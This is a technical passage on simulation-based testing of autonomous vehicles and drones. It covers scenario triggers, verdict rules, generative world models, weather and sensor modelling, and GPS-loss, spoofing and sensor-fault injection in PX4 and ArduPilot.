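OpenSCENARIO is a file format from ASAM, an industry standards body, for describing driving scenarios. A file lists the participants, describes the weather and other surroundings, and refers to a separate description of the road network. Users can change its parameters to create variations of the scenario. The file describes what happens in a "storyboard" made up of nested stories, acts and manoeuvres. According to ASAM's *Storyboard and entities*, a manoeuvre contains events, and each event starts an action when its conditions hold.

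In the van scenario, the participants are the car, the van and the pedestrian. The main event has one action, which is to walk across the road at 1.2 metres per second, and a trigger that fires when the car comes within 18 metres. Triggers can be more elaborate. The formula in ASAM's *Conditions and triggers* arranges conditions in groups. A trigger fires when all the conditions in at least one group are true, for example

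(car within 18 m **and** car faster than 10 km/h) **or** (30 seconds have passed).

The choice of trigger affects what the test measures. If the pedestrian sets off at a fixed time, a software version that drives slightly more slowly will still be far away, and it will pass without having faced the hazard. A trigger based on distance gives every version the same 18 metres in which to respond.

A scenario also needs a pass or fail rule. Menzel and his colleagues write that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when the tester adds the expected behaviour, and the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 also requires the acceptable variations. According to *OpenSCENARIO Support*, users of scenario_runner, CARLA's tool for running scenarios, can express these rules as stop triggers, which are the conditions that end a run.

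### Choosing the verdict rule

Whether a run passes can depend on the rule used to judge it. If the pedestrian in the slippery-road example walks at 1.5 metres per second instead of 1.2, the car still crosses the pedestrian's path at 18 km/h, but the pedestrian has just left the lane and is 26 centimetres from the side of the car. This run passes under a rule that forbids collisions but fails under one that requires a metre of clearance.

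In *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023) used a program to find difficult scenarios for a simulated drone. In the hardest ones, the drone hit an obstacle in 25% of flights, and either crashed or came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. The same data could therefore be reported as a 25% or an 84% failure rate, depending on whether near misses count as failures.

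Schmidt and Pretschner express their rule as a score for each run, the smallest value of *d*(*t*) − *s*(*t*), where *d*(*t*) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time *t* and *s*(*t*) is the required safety distance. A negative score is a failure. Unlike a plain pass or fail, the score also shows how close a passing run came to failing.

The tester should derive the threshold from a requirement on the system, such as the error in its position estimate plus a margin for gusts, and fix it before seeing the results. The tester also has to decide how to handle unavoidable collisions. Schmidt and Pretschner exclude them in advance by limiting the speed of moving obstacles and keeping them away from the take-off and landing areas.

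In the parked van scenario, whether a collision counts as a software failure depends on whether the scenario or the software sets the car's speed. At 50 km/h the car travels 6.9 metres before its brakes act, so it can't stop for a pedestrian who appears 8 metres ahead. The software isn't at fault if the scenario holds the car at 50 km/h until the pedestrian appears. But if the software chose that speed for passing a parked van, a careful driver might well call the collision a failure.

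Some pass/fail rules measure usefulness as well as safety. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, tested a four-legged inspection robot and counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal in time without a collision. A robot that stopped safely in front of an obstacle therefore failed, although it would have passed a rule that checked only for collisions. The older navigation algorithm succeeded in 40.3% of runs and the newer one in 71.2%. This comparison probably overstates the newer algorithm's advantage, because the tests came from a search for the older one's weaknesses.

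### Where scenarios come from

Most scenarios still start with experts. In the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 prescribes, a team combines situations with malfunctions and rates each combination by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and how well the people involved could control it. Experts can list hazards that no vehicle has ever encountered, but they miss any that don't occur to them, and Schmidt and Pretschner note that it is hard to tell whether a hand-made list is complete.

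Catalogues of standard tests make products comparable. For example, Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme, tests cars with a child dummy that runs out from behind parked cars, much like the example above. But every manufacturer knows the test in advance and can tune its software to the speeds and distances used.

Recordings of real driving and flying show combinations that occurred, with realistic timing, but they contain few dangerous events. ASAM allows a scenario to use recorded trajectories as well as described actions such as a lane change. Algorithms can group similar recordings, and each group can serve as the basis for a logical scenario with ranges taken from real data.

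### Traffic that reacts

Recorded scenarios have another weakness in a closed loop. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), Wang Liang, the chief architect of autonomous driving at the Chinese company Baidu, explains that pedestrians and vehicles in a replay keep to their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If a new software version changes lanes a second earlier than the original car did, the replayed drivers don't adjust as real drivers would, and one may drive into the tested car.

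Such a collision is a false alarm. Replay can also hide failures, because a recorded driver who braked for the original car will brake again at the same moment, even if the new version cuts in much more sharply. Some recorded behavior stays realistic when the car deviates from its original path. A pedestrian who never looked at the car, for example, would have walked the same way whatever it did. Gasgoo's article therefore goes too far in concluding that any deviation instantly invalidates the test data.

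Developers can instead make the traffic reactive. The simplest method is a set of rules, such as keeping a two-second gap and yielding to a car that is already in the lane. Such rules work poorly when drivers have to negotiate, for example when two meet in a street wide enough for one. A learned model can imitate how recorded drivers responded in similar situations, but it introduces its own errors. Simulated drivers that are too polite will make room for a car that barges in and so hide its fault, while overly erratic ones will cause crashes that no real driver would. The tester therefore needs to compare simulated reactions with recorded ones before trusting the test results.

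### Rebuilding a real flight with Surrealist

Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella built Surrealist to combine the realism of a recorded flight with the freedom to change the scene. The program takes the log of a real drone flight, finds a simulated scene in which the drone flies the same way, and then makes that scene harder to fly through. It tests the PX4 autopilot and its obstacle-avoidance module in the Gazebo simulator.

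Replaying the logged commands would not be enough, because the real and simulated drones differ in weight, motor power and sensor accuracy, and the wind is different too. The log also doesn't fully describe the obstacles. Surrealist therefore searches for them:

1. It places a box of arbitrary size somewhere on the planned route.
2. It simulates the mission five times, since identical runs differ slightly, and averages the five paths.
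3. It measures how far the average path is from the real one.
4. It changes one property of the box, such as its position along one axis, first by a step up and then by a step down. The initial step is 4 metres for moves and changes of size, and 30 degrees for rotations.
5. It keeps whichever change brings the path closer to the real one. After a series of successes in the same direction it doubles the step, and if both directions make the match worse it halves the step.
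6. It goes through the other properties in the same way, and repeats the whole cycle until nothing improves or it has used up its budget of simulations.

The measure in step 3 is dynamic time warping, which compares two paths even if the drone flew one of them more slowly. Let *s*ᵢ be the points of one path, *t*ⱼ those of the other, and *d* the distance between two points. The cost of matching the paths up to points *i* and *j* is

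*D*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*s*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ) + min{*D*(*i*−1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j*−1), *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1)}.

The three terms in the brackets correspond to advancing along one path, the other, or both. The value at the two end points is the distance between the paths.

The real flight took place in an empty car park with a shipping container about 12 metres long in the middle. The drone climbed to 3 metres, flew round the container to a point about 20 metres away and landed. Surrealist started with a 3-metre cube and ran ten searches from each of two starting positions. From the worse position, the average distance fell from 383.5 to 63.2, and the largest gap between matched points fell from 6.9 to 1.1 metres. From the better position, the distance fell from 116.1 to 59.1.

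Those final values are about as low as they could be, because even simulated flights through exactly the same scene differed by an average distance of 58.5 when Khatiri and colleagues compared them. However, a simulated flight can closely follow the original path even when the simulated obstacle differs from the real one. The ten searches ended with different boxes, and in the best run the box was less than half as long as the container, even after one dimension of the cube had grown by 2.8 metres. Such a scene reproduces this flight well, but it may not predict what the drone would have done on a different route past the real container.

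For the second stage, the team used a similar but purely simulated mission. The drone flew at 10 metres' altitude to a point 50 metres away, past a box the size of a small building, and returned. Surrealist added a second box of the same size and moved it around to minimize

(smallest total distance to all obstacles) + 2 × (smallest distance to any one obstacle),

where the minimum in each case is over the points of the flight path. Each arrangement got ten simulated flights, and the program scored it by the worst of them.

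In the starting arrangement, the drone kept 3.4 metres from the obstacles. All ten searches found an arrangement in which it crashed, after 37 arrangements on average, or about four hours of simulation. The second box had moved almost 8 metres towards the first. When the boxes were slightly closer still, the drone reliably flew safely round the outside. A person placing boxes by hand could easily have tried a wide gap and a narrow one, seen the drone fly safely both times, and missed the dangerous width in between. These crashes happened in simulation, so they are evidence of a fault to investigate rather than proof that a real drone would hit the building.

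### Generative world models

Surrealist changes a scene by moving boxes. A generative world model instead learns from recordings how scenes look and develop, and produces new sensor readings directly. In testing, it replaces the simulator's graphics and sensor models, and sometimes the other simulated drivers.

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, is adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can describe the weather or an entire scene in words, set the positions and behaviour of other road users, or change the traffic lights. They can also specify the driving actions to test, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it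 actually yielded. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

Baidu introduced its Apollo World model in November 2026 and uses it to test its robotaxi service, Apollo Go. The most detailed account is *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The model receives the current scene and the car's steering, throttle and brake commands. It predicts how the surrounding traffic will move, generates matching camera images and lidar data, and passes them to the driving software. The software then issues new commands, and the cycle repeats. The simulated cars and pedestrians are agents with their own goals, and engineers can make them more aggressive or more cautious. A test can cover a whole taxi trip, from accepting the order to dropping off the passenger.

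机器之心 argues that Waymo's public demonstrations rely more than Baidu's on engineers setting up the interactions, and don't show a complete trip. The article clearly favours Baidu, and demonstrations are a weak guide to what either company can do internally.

Both models differ from scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting, which have gaps wherever the recording has no data. Waymo's model fills those gaps with plausible detail learned from other data. In the van scenario, a reconstruction might show a blur on the van's hidden side, while a generative model would show a door there, whether or not the real van had one.

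Neither launch came with a measured error rate. Waymo's announcement consists of demonstrations, and Baidu's figures mostly concern scale. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports training on more than a billion frames, and *Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026) reports up to 100,000 simulated kilometres a day. At that pace, Apollo World could simulate 700,000 kilometres in a week, the same distance Baidu drives in road tests of each new version of its driving model. Baidu also proposed criteria for judging world models, including physical accuracy and stability over time.

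*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for two smaller, open models, Vista and Epona. The researchers commanded the models to carry out manoeuvres such as turning or slowing down in 400 scenes. A separate network then estimated from the generated video what the car had done.

| Measurement | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
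| Visual difference from real footage (Fréchet Video Distance; lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos in which the car ends within 3 m of the right place | 8% | 28% |
| Time for which the average error stays within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista made the more realistic video but followed commands less well. The estimating network was off by 0.77 metres on real footage, which is too little to explain the difference. The van scenario takes two seconds, so it would fit within Epona's limit in the last row but not Vista's, and a taxi trip would fit within neither. These numbers don't carry over to Waymo's or Baidu's much newer systems, but they do show that realistic video is poor evidence that a model responds correctly to the car. Similarly, in the *WorldLens*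 (2025) benchmark, no model did best on every aspect, and those with good textures often violated physics.

### Checking an event that never happened

The main objection to using such generative models to evaluate driving software, as Oefinger and colleagues state it, is that they produce futures nobody has recorded. Engineers therefore cannot compare the output with measurements and report the error, as they can for a conventional simulator. The problem is worse for unusual manoeuvres, such as swerving at full lock. The model learned from logs of mostly human driving, where these manoeuvres are rare, so it has to extrapolate when the tested software performs one.

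Neither a conventional simulator nor a learned one can be checked against a recording of a scene that nobody has filmed, such as a particular elephant on a motorway. But engineers can check a conventional simulator's tyre and lidar models separately, on ordinary roads. A single learned network has fewer parts to check.

Some checks are still possible. NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) compares generated lidar data with real sweeps and counts how many objects with enough real lidar points also have enough generated points in the same place. A model that leaves out pedestrians in ordinary streets is unlikely to render them properly in a flood. Success in ordinary streets is weaker evidence, because the model's performance in a flood remains untested.

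Oefinger and colleagues propose limiting the claims instead. On their five-level scale, a model must first produce coherent video and respond to the car's actions. It must then have a stated set of conditions and length of time for which it is valid, and give no verdict outside them. Next, its developers must be able to tell the model's errors from the driving software's. At the top level, results in the model must correlate with real results within the stated conditions. The proposal is sensible, but in making it they largely concede the objection. A tornado will usually fall outside the stated conditions, so passing the tornado test doesn't count. They also acknowledge that there are no general methods yet for detecting when a model has left its valid range.

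The objection has less force when the aim is to find faults. If the software drives into generated floodwater, engineers can check the sensor data to see whether the water was recognizable, then repeat the situation in a conventional simulator or on a test track. If it was a false alarm, they can discard it, having lost only some time. A pass doesn't prompt anyone to make these checks, so a mistaken pass can go unnoticed.

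A developer with a large fleet could also test the model on rare events its vehicles have recorded. It could keep recordings of floods and wrong-way drivers out of the training data, generate similar events, and check whether the driving software behaves the same way in the recorded and generated versions. This would provide evidence about events the fleet has encountered, such as floods, but not about those it hasn't, such as an elephant on the road. Waymo's announcement reports no such comparison.

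## Extreme weather, lost GPS and failed sensors

To simulate bad weather or broken equipment, a tester has to decide which part of the simulation to change. A harsh environment, such as a gale or an icy road, changes the forces on the vehicle. A degraded measurement comes from a sensor that works as designed but receives a worse signal, such as a lidar in fog. A component fault is a broken part. These changes enter the closed loop at different points. As before, *h* is the sensor model, π is the software under test and *f* is the physics.

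| What changes | Examples | Where it enters the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | wind, ice on propellers, wet asphalt | the physics, *f* |
| Measurement | lidar in fog, raindrops on a lens, jammed GPS | the sensor model, *h* |
| Component | frozen gyroscope, dead motor | between *h* and π for a sensor, between π and *f* for a motor or brake |

Simulating a single storm can require changes to how the vehicle moves, what its sensors record and which parts fail. Freezing rain puts ice on a drone's propellers and drops on its camera lens, and water may get into a connector. If the tester changes only the camera images, which generative models make easy, a road that looks snowy will still have the grip of a dry one.

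### Wind and ice on a drone

Air pushes on a drone according to the drone's velocity relative to the air, not to the ground. With **v** for the drone's velocity and **w** for the wind's, a simple drag model is

**F** = −½ρ*C*ₐ*A* |**v** − **w**| (**v** − **w**),

where ρ is the density of air and *C*ₐ*A* the drag area. To hover in a steady wind, the drone has to tilt until the sideways part of its thrust cancels this force. A 1.5-kilogram quadcopter with a drag area of 0.03 square metres has to tilt by about 10 degrees in a wind of 12 metres per second. In twice the wind, the force is four times as large and the tilt about 36 degrees, which leaves the motors much less thrust in reserve for gusts.

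Simulators usually generate gusts by filtering random noise so that the wind changes gradually. In the widely used Dryden turbulence model, the correlation time, which sets how quickly the wind changes, is *L*/*V*, where *L* is the typical size of an eddy and *V* is the aircraft's airspeed. Engineers developed the model for aeroplanes, which cross an eddy before it has time to change, so it suits a hovering drone poorly. A simple implementation also applies the same wind to the whole airframe, so a gust reaches all the rotors at once.

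Simulators model steady wind and turbulence over open ground fairly well, but not the wind behind the corner of a building, because that wind can reverse within a few metres and depends on the building's shape. To include this wind, a tester has to compute the airflow around the buildings separately and load it into the simulator.

A headwind also uses up more of the drone's battery on the way home. A drone that cruises at 12 metres per second through the air covers only 4 metres of ground per second against a headwind of 8, so the flight home takes three times as long as in calm air. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a failsafe that compares the remaining battery time with the time needed to return. If PX4 measures the battery itself, this failsafe never triggers unless someone has entered the battery's capacity. The capacity is unset by default, and PX4 doesn't warn that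 the failsafe won't work without it. A simulated headwind can reveal the missing setting, but only if the simulated drone has the same settings as the real one.

The separate high-wind failsafe is also off by default. It depends on a wind estimate, which a multicopter can derive from the drag its accelerometers measure. PX4 advises tuning the drag coefficients from a flight in still air. If the simulated drag differs from the real aircraft's, coefficients tuned for one may give wrong wind estimates in the other.

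Ice roughens propellers and changes their shape. A propeller's thrust is roughly *k*ₜω² and the power it absorbs *k*ₚω³, where ω is its rotation speed. If ice reduces *k*ₜ by 20%, the propeller has to turn 12% faster to support the same weight, which takes 40% more power even if *k*ₚ stays the same. If ice also raises *k*ₚ by half, the power more than doubles. The motors may reach their maximum speed before they can supply that much power.

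These changes are easy to put into a simulator. Predicting how fast the ice will form is much harder, because that depends on temperature, the amount of water in the air and the size of the droplets. Ice can also break off one blade before the other and make the drone vibrate. An icing test with chosen coefficients therefore shows how the autopilot handles a given loss of lift, but not how long the drone could stay in a particular cloud.

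### Fog, rain and snow on the sensors

Fog weakens light exponentially with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility *V* as the distance at which only 5% of the original contrast remains, so exp(−α*V*) = 0.05. This gives α ≈ 3/*V* for the attenuation coefficient α, by the same logarithm as in the rule of three. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so the fraction of the clear-air signal that returns from range *R* is

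exp(−2α*R*).

At a visibility of 100 metres, α is 0.03 per metre. For an object 50 metres away, the fraction is exp(−3), or about 5%.

Even in clear air, the lidar return from a surface larger than the beam weakens with the square of the distance. With the fog's effect added, a lidar that can just detect a dark coat at 100 metres in clear air can detect it at only about 35 metres in this fog. A camera in daylight does somewhat better, because the light from the object crosses the fog only once. At 50 metres, the camera retains about 22% of the contrast.

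The formula works well for the average loss of light in uniform fog. It leaves out the light that droplets scatter straight back into the lidar, which can produce false points close to the sensor. Snowflakes and the spray behind a lorry can also produce false points, in patterns that change from moment to moment. Whether these points stop the car depends on the lidar's built-in filtering, which the manufacturer may not disclose. At night, fog lit by the headlights causes a similar problem for cameras.

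Water on the sensor itself needs a different model, because it blocks part of the view at every distance. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulate raindrops on a lens by drawing short, slanted streaks across the image. Inside a streak, a pixel becomes

*tI* + (1 − *t*)*N*,

where *I* is its original brightness, *t* the transparency of the water and *N* random noise that represents refraction. Outside the streaks, the image stays the same. A real drop bends light from another part of the scene into the camera, often as a tiny upside-down image, whereas random noise has no such structure.

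Their tool, FADE, contains 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. The researchers injected them into Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in 100 simulated scenarios per fault and repeated the experiment ten times. They ran each scenario with and without the fault, and attributed violations to the fault only if the run without it had gone well. Violations included collisions, obstructing other road users, speeding, running red lights and failing to reach the destination.

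| Cause | Violations per 100 scenarios, camera | Violations per 100 scenarios, lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor knocked to a different angle | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor knocked out of place | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 for rain, 22.6 for snow | 85.8 (category also covers mist and mud) |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo combines lidar and camera data but depends on the lidar for distances. A lidar turned by one degree misplaces an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, which can put a parked car in the wrong lane. A tilted camera does less harm because the lidar data still give the object's position. When the camera image had a reddish tint, Apollo misidentified green lights as red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it misidentified yellow lights as green and drove on.

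FADE searches for the most harmful settings of each fault, so these counts show how often some version of the fault could cause a violation, not how dangerous ordinary rain is. They also depend on the range of settings the search may try. Ice on the lens caused only 2.7 violations per 100 scenarios, although Tian and colleagues describe heavy ice as a severe obstruction. A fog effect they took from an earlier benchmark caused 0.3. That count is hard to interpret without knowing the visibility, since fog that cuts a lidar's range to 35 metres should matter to a car at speed.

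To compare the simulation with reality, Tian and colleagues reproduced five of the faults on a real car running Apollo. They covered the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned the lidar, moved it to a different position, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. In each of five rounds, they tried ten simulated violations per fault. On average, the real car reproduced 60% of the violations for the covered lens, 62% for confetti, about 80% for the two lidar faults and 92% for strong light.

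Strong light was the only environmental condition among the five, so the experiment supports the glare model much more than the models of rain, snow and ice. It also tested only cases that had failed in simulation, so it measured the rate of false alarms, between 8% and 40% depending on the fault, but not the rate of missed failures.

### Grip on a wet road

Most driving simulators represent grip as a friction coefficient, and they model its effect on braking well. A car braking fully from 100 km/h stops in about 49 metres with a coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, and about 79 metres with 0.5, a plausible value for a wet road.

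In deeper water, grip changes with speed, so a single friction coefficient can't describe it. Above a certain speed, the tyres can't push the water aside fast enough, so they ride up on it and lose nearly all their grip. That speed depends on the depth of the water, the tread and the tyre pressure. If only the left wheels are in a puddle, the car also pulls to one side when it brakes. Simulators can assign different friction to different patches of road, but matching a real street requires knowing where water collects on it.

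Driving software usually cannot measure tyre grip directly. A useful wet-road scenario therefore reduces the simulated tyres' grip without giving the software the new value, and checks whether the software slows down because of the rain or only after the wheels begin to slip.

### Lost, jammed and spoofed GPS

GPS loss means the autopilot gets no usable position, for example because the drone is under a bridge or the receiver has failed. Jamming is radio noise that drowns out the satellite signals. It may cause a complete loss, but a receiver near the edge of the jammer's range can also keep reporting positions with growing errors. Spoofing replaces the satellite signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver reports a false position that looks normal.

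One command can simulate GPS loss in PX4. PX4's *System Failure Injection* describes three GPS faults: "off" stops the readings, "stuck" repeats the last one, and "wrong" changes the reported fix quality and jamming state. "Wrong" does not change the position, so it does not simulate spoofing. To simulate spoofing, *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) altered the positions on their way from the simulated sensor to PX4. The attack began fifteen seconds into the flight. The drone's estimated position stayed close to the true one at first, then moved away from it.

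PX4's estimator, EKF2, has a statistical check against bad positions. It rejects a reading if

|*z* − *ẑ*| > *k*√*S*,

where *z* is the measured position, *ẑ* the predicted one, *S* the variance expected for the difference between them, and *k* a limit that the user can set. A sudden jump of 100 metres fails this check. A false position that moves away at half a metre per second may pass every time, because each accepted reading shifts the next prediction slightly in the same direction. After two minutes the drone is 60 metres off course.

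A large jump in the spoofed GPS position can also succeed if it lasts long enough. In PX4's default mode, the estimator resets to the GPS position when it has rejected the readings for too long and has no other source of position. ArduPilot, the other major open-source autopilot, resets after about seven seconds, according to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*. Resetting is sensible if the GPS was right and the estimate had drifted, but during a spoofing attack it makes the estimator adopt the false position. A five-second spoofing test would be too short to reveal ArduPilot's reset.

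A second GPS receiver helps with some of these faults, because PX4 can trigger a failsafe if the two disagree by more than 5 metres horizontally for two seconds. This would catch one faulty receiver, but probably not a spoofer whose signal reaches both. If the false signal is present when the drone starts up, PX4 has no earlier position to check it against.

Simulators can accurately reproduce missing GPS readings and false positions chosen by the tester. Most don't simulate the radio signals or the inside of the receiver, so they can't predict at what distance a particular jammer will stop a particular receiver, or whether the receiver will lock on to a counterfeit signal. Most also model reflections from buildings only crudely, though these can shift a position by many metres. Testers need a real receiver and a signal generator on a test bench to study these effects.

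### A GPS-loss test on PX4, step by step

A basic test runs as follows.

1. The tester starts PX4 with Gazebo, enables failure injection and sends a quadcopter on a mission. GPS is its only source of horizontal position.
2. On a straight part of the route, the tester enters `failure gps off`, then checks the log to make sure that the readings have stopped.
3. EKF2 goes on predicting the drone's motion from the inertial sensors. The barometer still corrects the height and the compass the heading, but nothing corrects the horizontal position, so its uncertainty grows.
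4. PX4 declares the position invalid when too much time has passed since the last measurement that limits the drift in speed. For a hovering drone, it also does so when the estimated horizontal error exceeds a threshold.
5. PX4 then chooses a failsafe. In an autonomous mission, it uses Return mode if it has a global position and a home position, Land mode if it has only a local position estimate, and Descend mode if it has neither. This quadcopter should end up in Descend mode.
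6. After the landing, the tester enters `failure gps ok`, and checks how long the failsafe took to start, which mode PX4 chose and where the drone came down.

The check in the second step matters because PX4 sometimes accepts a command that has no effect. For example, PX4's built-in simulator, SIH, doesn't apply airspeed faults, but the command still returns a success message. PX4 runs its recommended automated tests in SIH, so a tester who skips the check could record a pass for an airspeed fault that never happened.

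For the last step, the tester needs the drone's true position from the simulator, because the drone's own estimate has gone wrong. In Descend mode, the drone controls its descent but not its horizontal position. If it descends 30 metres at 1 metre per second in a wind of 5 metres per second, it can drift up to 150 metres. This run would pass a rule that requires only a gentle landing, even if the drone landed on a motorway.

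The drift before the failsafe starts is easy to calculate. Suppose that the accelerometer reading has a constant error *b*. The error in speed after time *t* is *bt*, and the error in position is

½*bt*².

With *b* = 0.05 m/s², the position estimate is off by 0.6 metres after 5 seconds, 22.5 metres after 30 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The controller keeps the *estimated* position on the route, so the real drone ends up off the route by the same distance.

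Here *b* is the error that remains after EKF2 has estimated and removed the sensor's bias. It can be much larger just after start-up, when PX4 assumes an uncertainty of 0.2 m/s². An error of that size would produce a position error of 90 metres after 30 seconds. An error in the estimated tilt has the same effect, because part of gravity then looks like horizontal acceleration. A tilt error of 0.3 degrees produces about 0.05 m/s². If the gyroscope drifts, the tilt error grows and the position error increases with the cube of time.

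A simulated accelerometer with almost no bias will produce far less drift than this. The tester can correct this by injecting a bias just after the GPS loss, when EKF2 no longer has a position to compare it with. PX4 adds the bias to all three axes at once, so 0.05 m/s² on each gives a horizontal error of about 32 metres after 30 seconds, if the failsafe doesn't end the mission first.

Reports from PX4 users show that the effect of losing GPS depends heavily on the aircraft. In *Neat experiements with fixed wing loss of GPS*, a forum post about an older version of PX4, a team stopped the GPS driver on a real fixed-wing drone and let it circle. The failsafe started more than six minutes later. With inertial sensors alone and the bias above, the position error would have been over 3 kilometres by then. Fixed-wing drones can also use airspeed to limit drift, which probably explains the long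 flight. The team measured the error by restarting the GPS and seeing how far the position jumped, and concluded that the estimator had underestimated its error.

*Failsafe Triggered*, another forum post, describes a drone that landed "blind" because EKF2 had stopped using GPS for five or six seconds, although the signal was good. The post attributes part of the problem to a hard-coded one-second timeout that overrode the user's setting. Switching off GPS in a simulator reproduces the consequences of such a bug, but reproducing its cause would require a simulated receiver with the same message timing as the real one.

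PX4 also has an experimental setting for drones with another source of position or speed, such as a downward-facing camera that measures movement over the ground. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* explains that, with this setting, the estimator ignores unreliable GPS data and the drone continues its mission. The return of GPS needs testing as well as its loss, because the drone may jerk when the estimator corrects the accumulated drift.

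In *Are UAVs' Flight Controller Software Reliable?* (2022), Khan, Ivaki and Madeira ran a larger set of GPS tests on PX4, with faults from slight noise to spoofing and complete loss. They found that the estimator tolerated small faults, including frozen readings, but handled random or invalid values badly. Faults lasting 30 seconds or more had a noticeable effect. In the hardware-in-the-loop tests of *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023), weak, interrupted and deceptive GPS signals in level flight all disrupted a military drone's task, but the drone could still land.

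### Why a car depends less on GPS

Many robotaxis find their position by matching lidar returns or camera images against a detailed map, as Autoware does, and use GPS mainly to start the search in the right place. Between matches, the car can measure its speed from the rotation of its wheels. A 1% error in wheel speed adds about 4 metres of position error along the road in 30 seconds at 50 km/h, and this error grows in proportion to distance rather than the square of time. A car that loses its position can also slow down and stop, whereas a drone has to land without knowing where it is.

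The difference shrinks when other conditions get worse at the same time. Map matching works poorly on a featureless road or when snowdrifts have changed the shape of the surroundings, and wheel speeds are unreliable when the wheels slip. For a car that uses these methods, losing GPS on a clear day in a city street is therefore an easy test, but losing it in heavy snow is much harder. The simulator then has to model the lidar, the grip and the shape of the snow correctly together. Cars that navigate by GPS and lane markings, without a detailed map, depend more on GPS.

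### Failed sensors and motors

Many drones carry spare inertial sensors. PX4 can run a separate copy of its estimator for each combination of inertial sensor and compass. With two of each, it runs four copies and uses the one whose data are most consistent. Testers can make one sensor fail to check this switching, or make all of them fail to check what happens when switching can't help.

Khan, Ivaki and Madeira made all of them fail in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience* (2024). They simulated ten PX4 missions over Valencia and injected faults into the accelerometers, the gyroscopes or both, 90 seconds after take-off. They used seven kinds of fault, including frozen, random and maximum values, and each lasted 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. With ten fault-free flights for comparison, this made 850 runs. Their results are shown below, converted to shares of all the runs with faults.

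| Length of fault | Mission completed | Crash | Failsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| 5 seconds | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| 10 seconds | 11% | 62% | 27% |
| 30 seconds | 10% | 30% | 59% |

Most of the damage happened in the first two seconds. The failsafe took at least 1.9 seconds to start, so a short fault could end before PX4 reacted and leave the drone with a badly wrong estimate of its attitude. This may be why 2-second faults caused more crashes than 30-second ones.

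The kind of fault mattered as much as its length. When the gyroscopes read zero, 40% of missions succeeded, probably because a drone in steady flight hardly rotates, so zero is close to the true value. No missions succeeded when the gyroscopes were stuck at their minimum value. Each kind of fault had only 40 runs, so some differences may be due to chance, such as the seven missions that succeeded with both sensors at their maximum compared with only one when either sensor alone was at its maximum.

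These percentages apply only when every inertial sensor fails at once, which is rare unless the cause is an attack or a shared defect, so they don't measure a drone's overall risk of crashing. The study's distance figures may be inaccurate because Khan and colleagues measured distance with the drone's own position estimate, which the faults had corrupted.

A drone can crash even when its failsafe starts. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) tested ArduPilot in emulation with two kinds of false sensor data. When the autopilot received old data, the failsafe started and landed the drone safely every time. When it received the sensor's default values, the failsafe started every time after about 1.2 seconds, but the drone always crashed because the controller could no longer stabilize it.

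The timing of a fault also matters. Khan and colleagues injected every fault at the same interval after take-off. *Avis* (2021) instead focuses on changes of flight mode, such as the switch from take-off to cruising, when the software is changing its targets and how it uses the sensors. The tool adds code to the simulated sensor drivers, detects each change of mode and makes a sensor fail around it. It found ten previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4 that a test with a fault in the middle of a straight leg could easily miss.

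The result of a motor-failure test can depend on whether the failure is reported to the autopilot. PX4's "motor off" fault stops a motor and reports the failure, so the software can redistribute thrust among the others. "Motor wrong" stops the motor without reporting it, as happens with motor controllers that send no feedback. A drone that passes the test with "off" can still crash with "wrong", because "off" doesn't test whether the autopilot can detect the failure. PX4 can inject the same faults on a real aircraft, even from a switch on the remote control, so a team can repeat a simulated test in flight at a safe height.

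Clean failures are the easiest to simulate. PX4 lists "intermittent" as a fault type but doesn't implement it for any sensor, so a tester who wants to imitate a loose connector has to switch a fault on and off from a script and guess the pattern.

For cars, testers can corrupt the output of the perception software directly instead of simulating the sensors. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in 9,661 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights and compared them with 8,695 normal ones. Missing vehicles, blind regions, phantom vehicles, delayed information and errors in the angle of objects all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly increase collisions.

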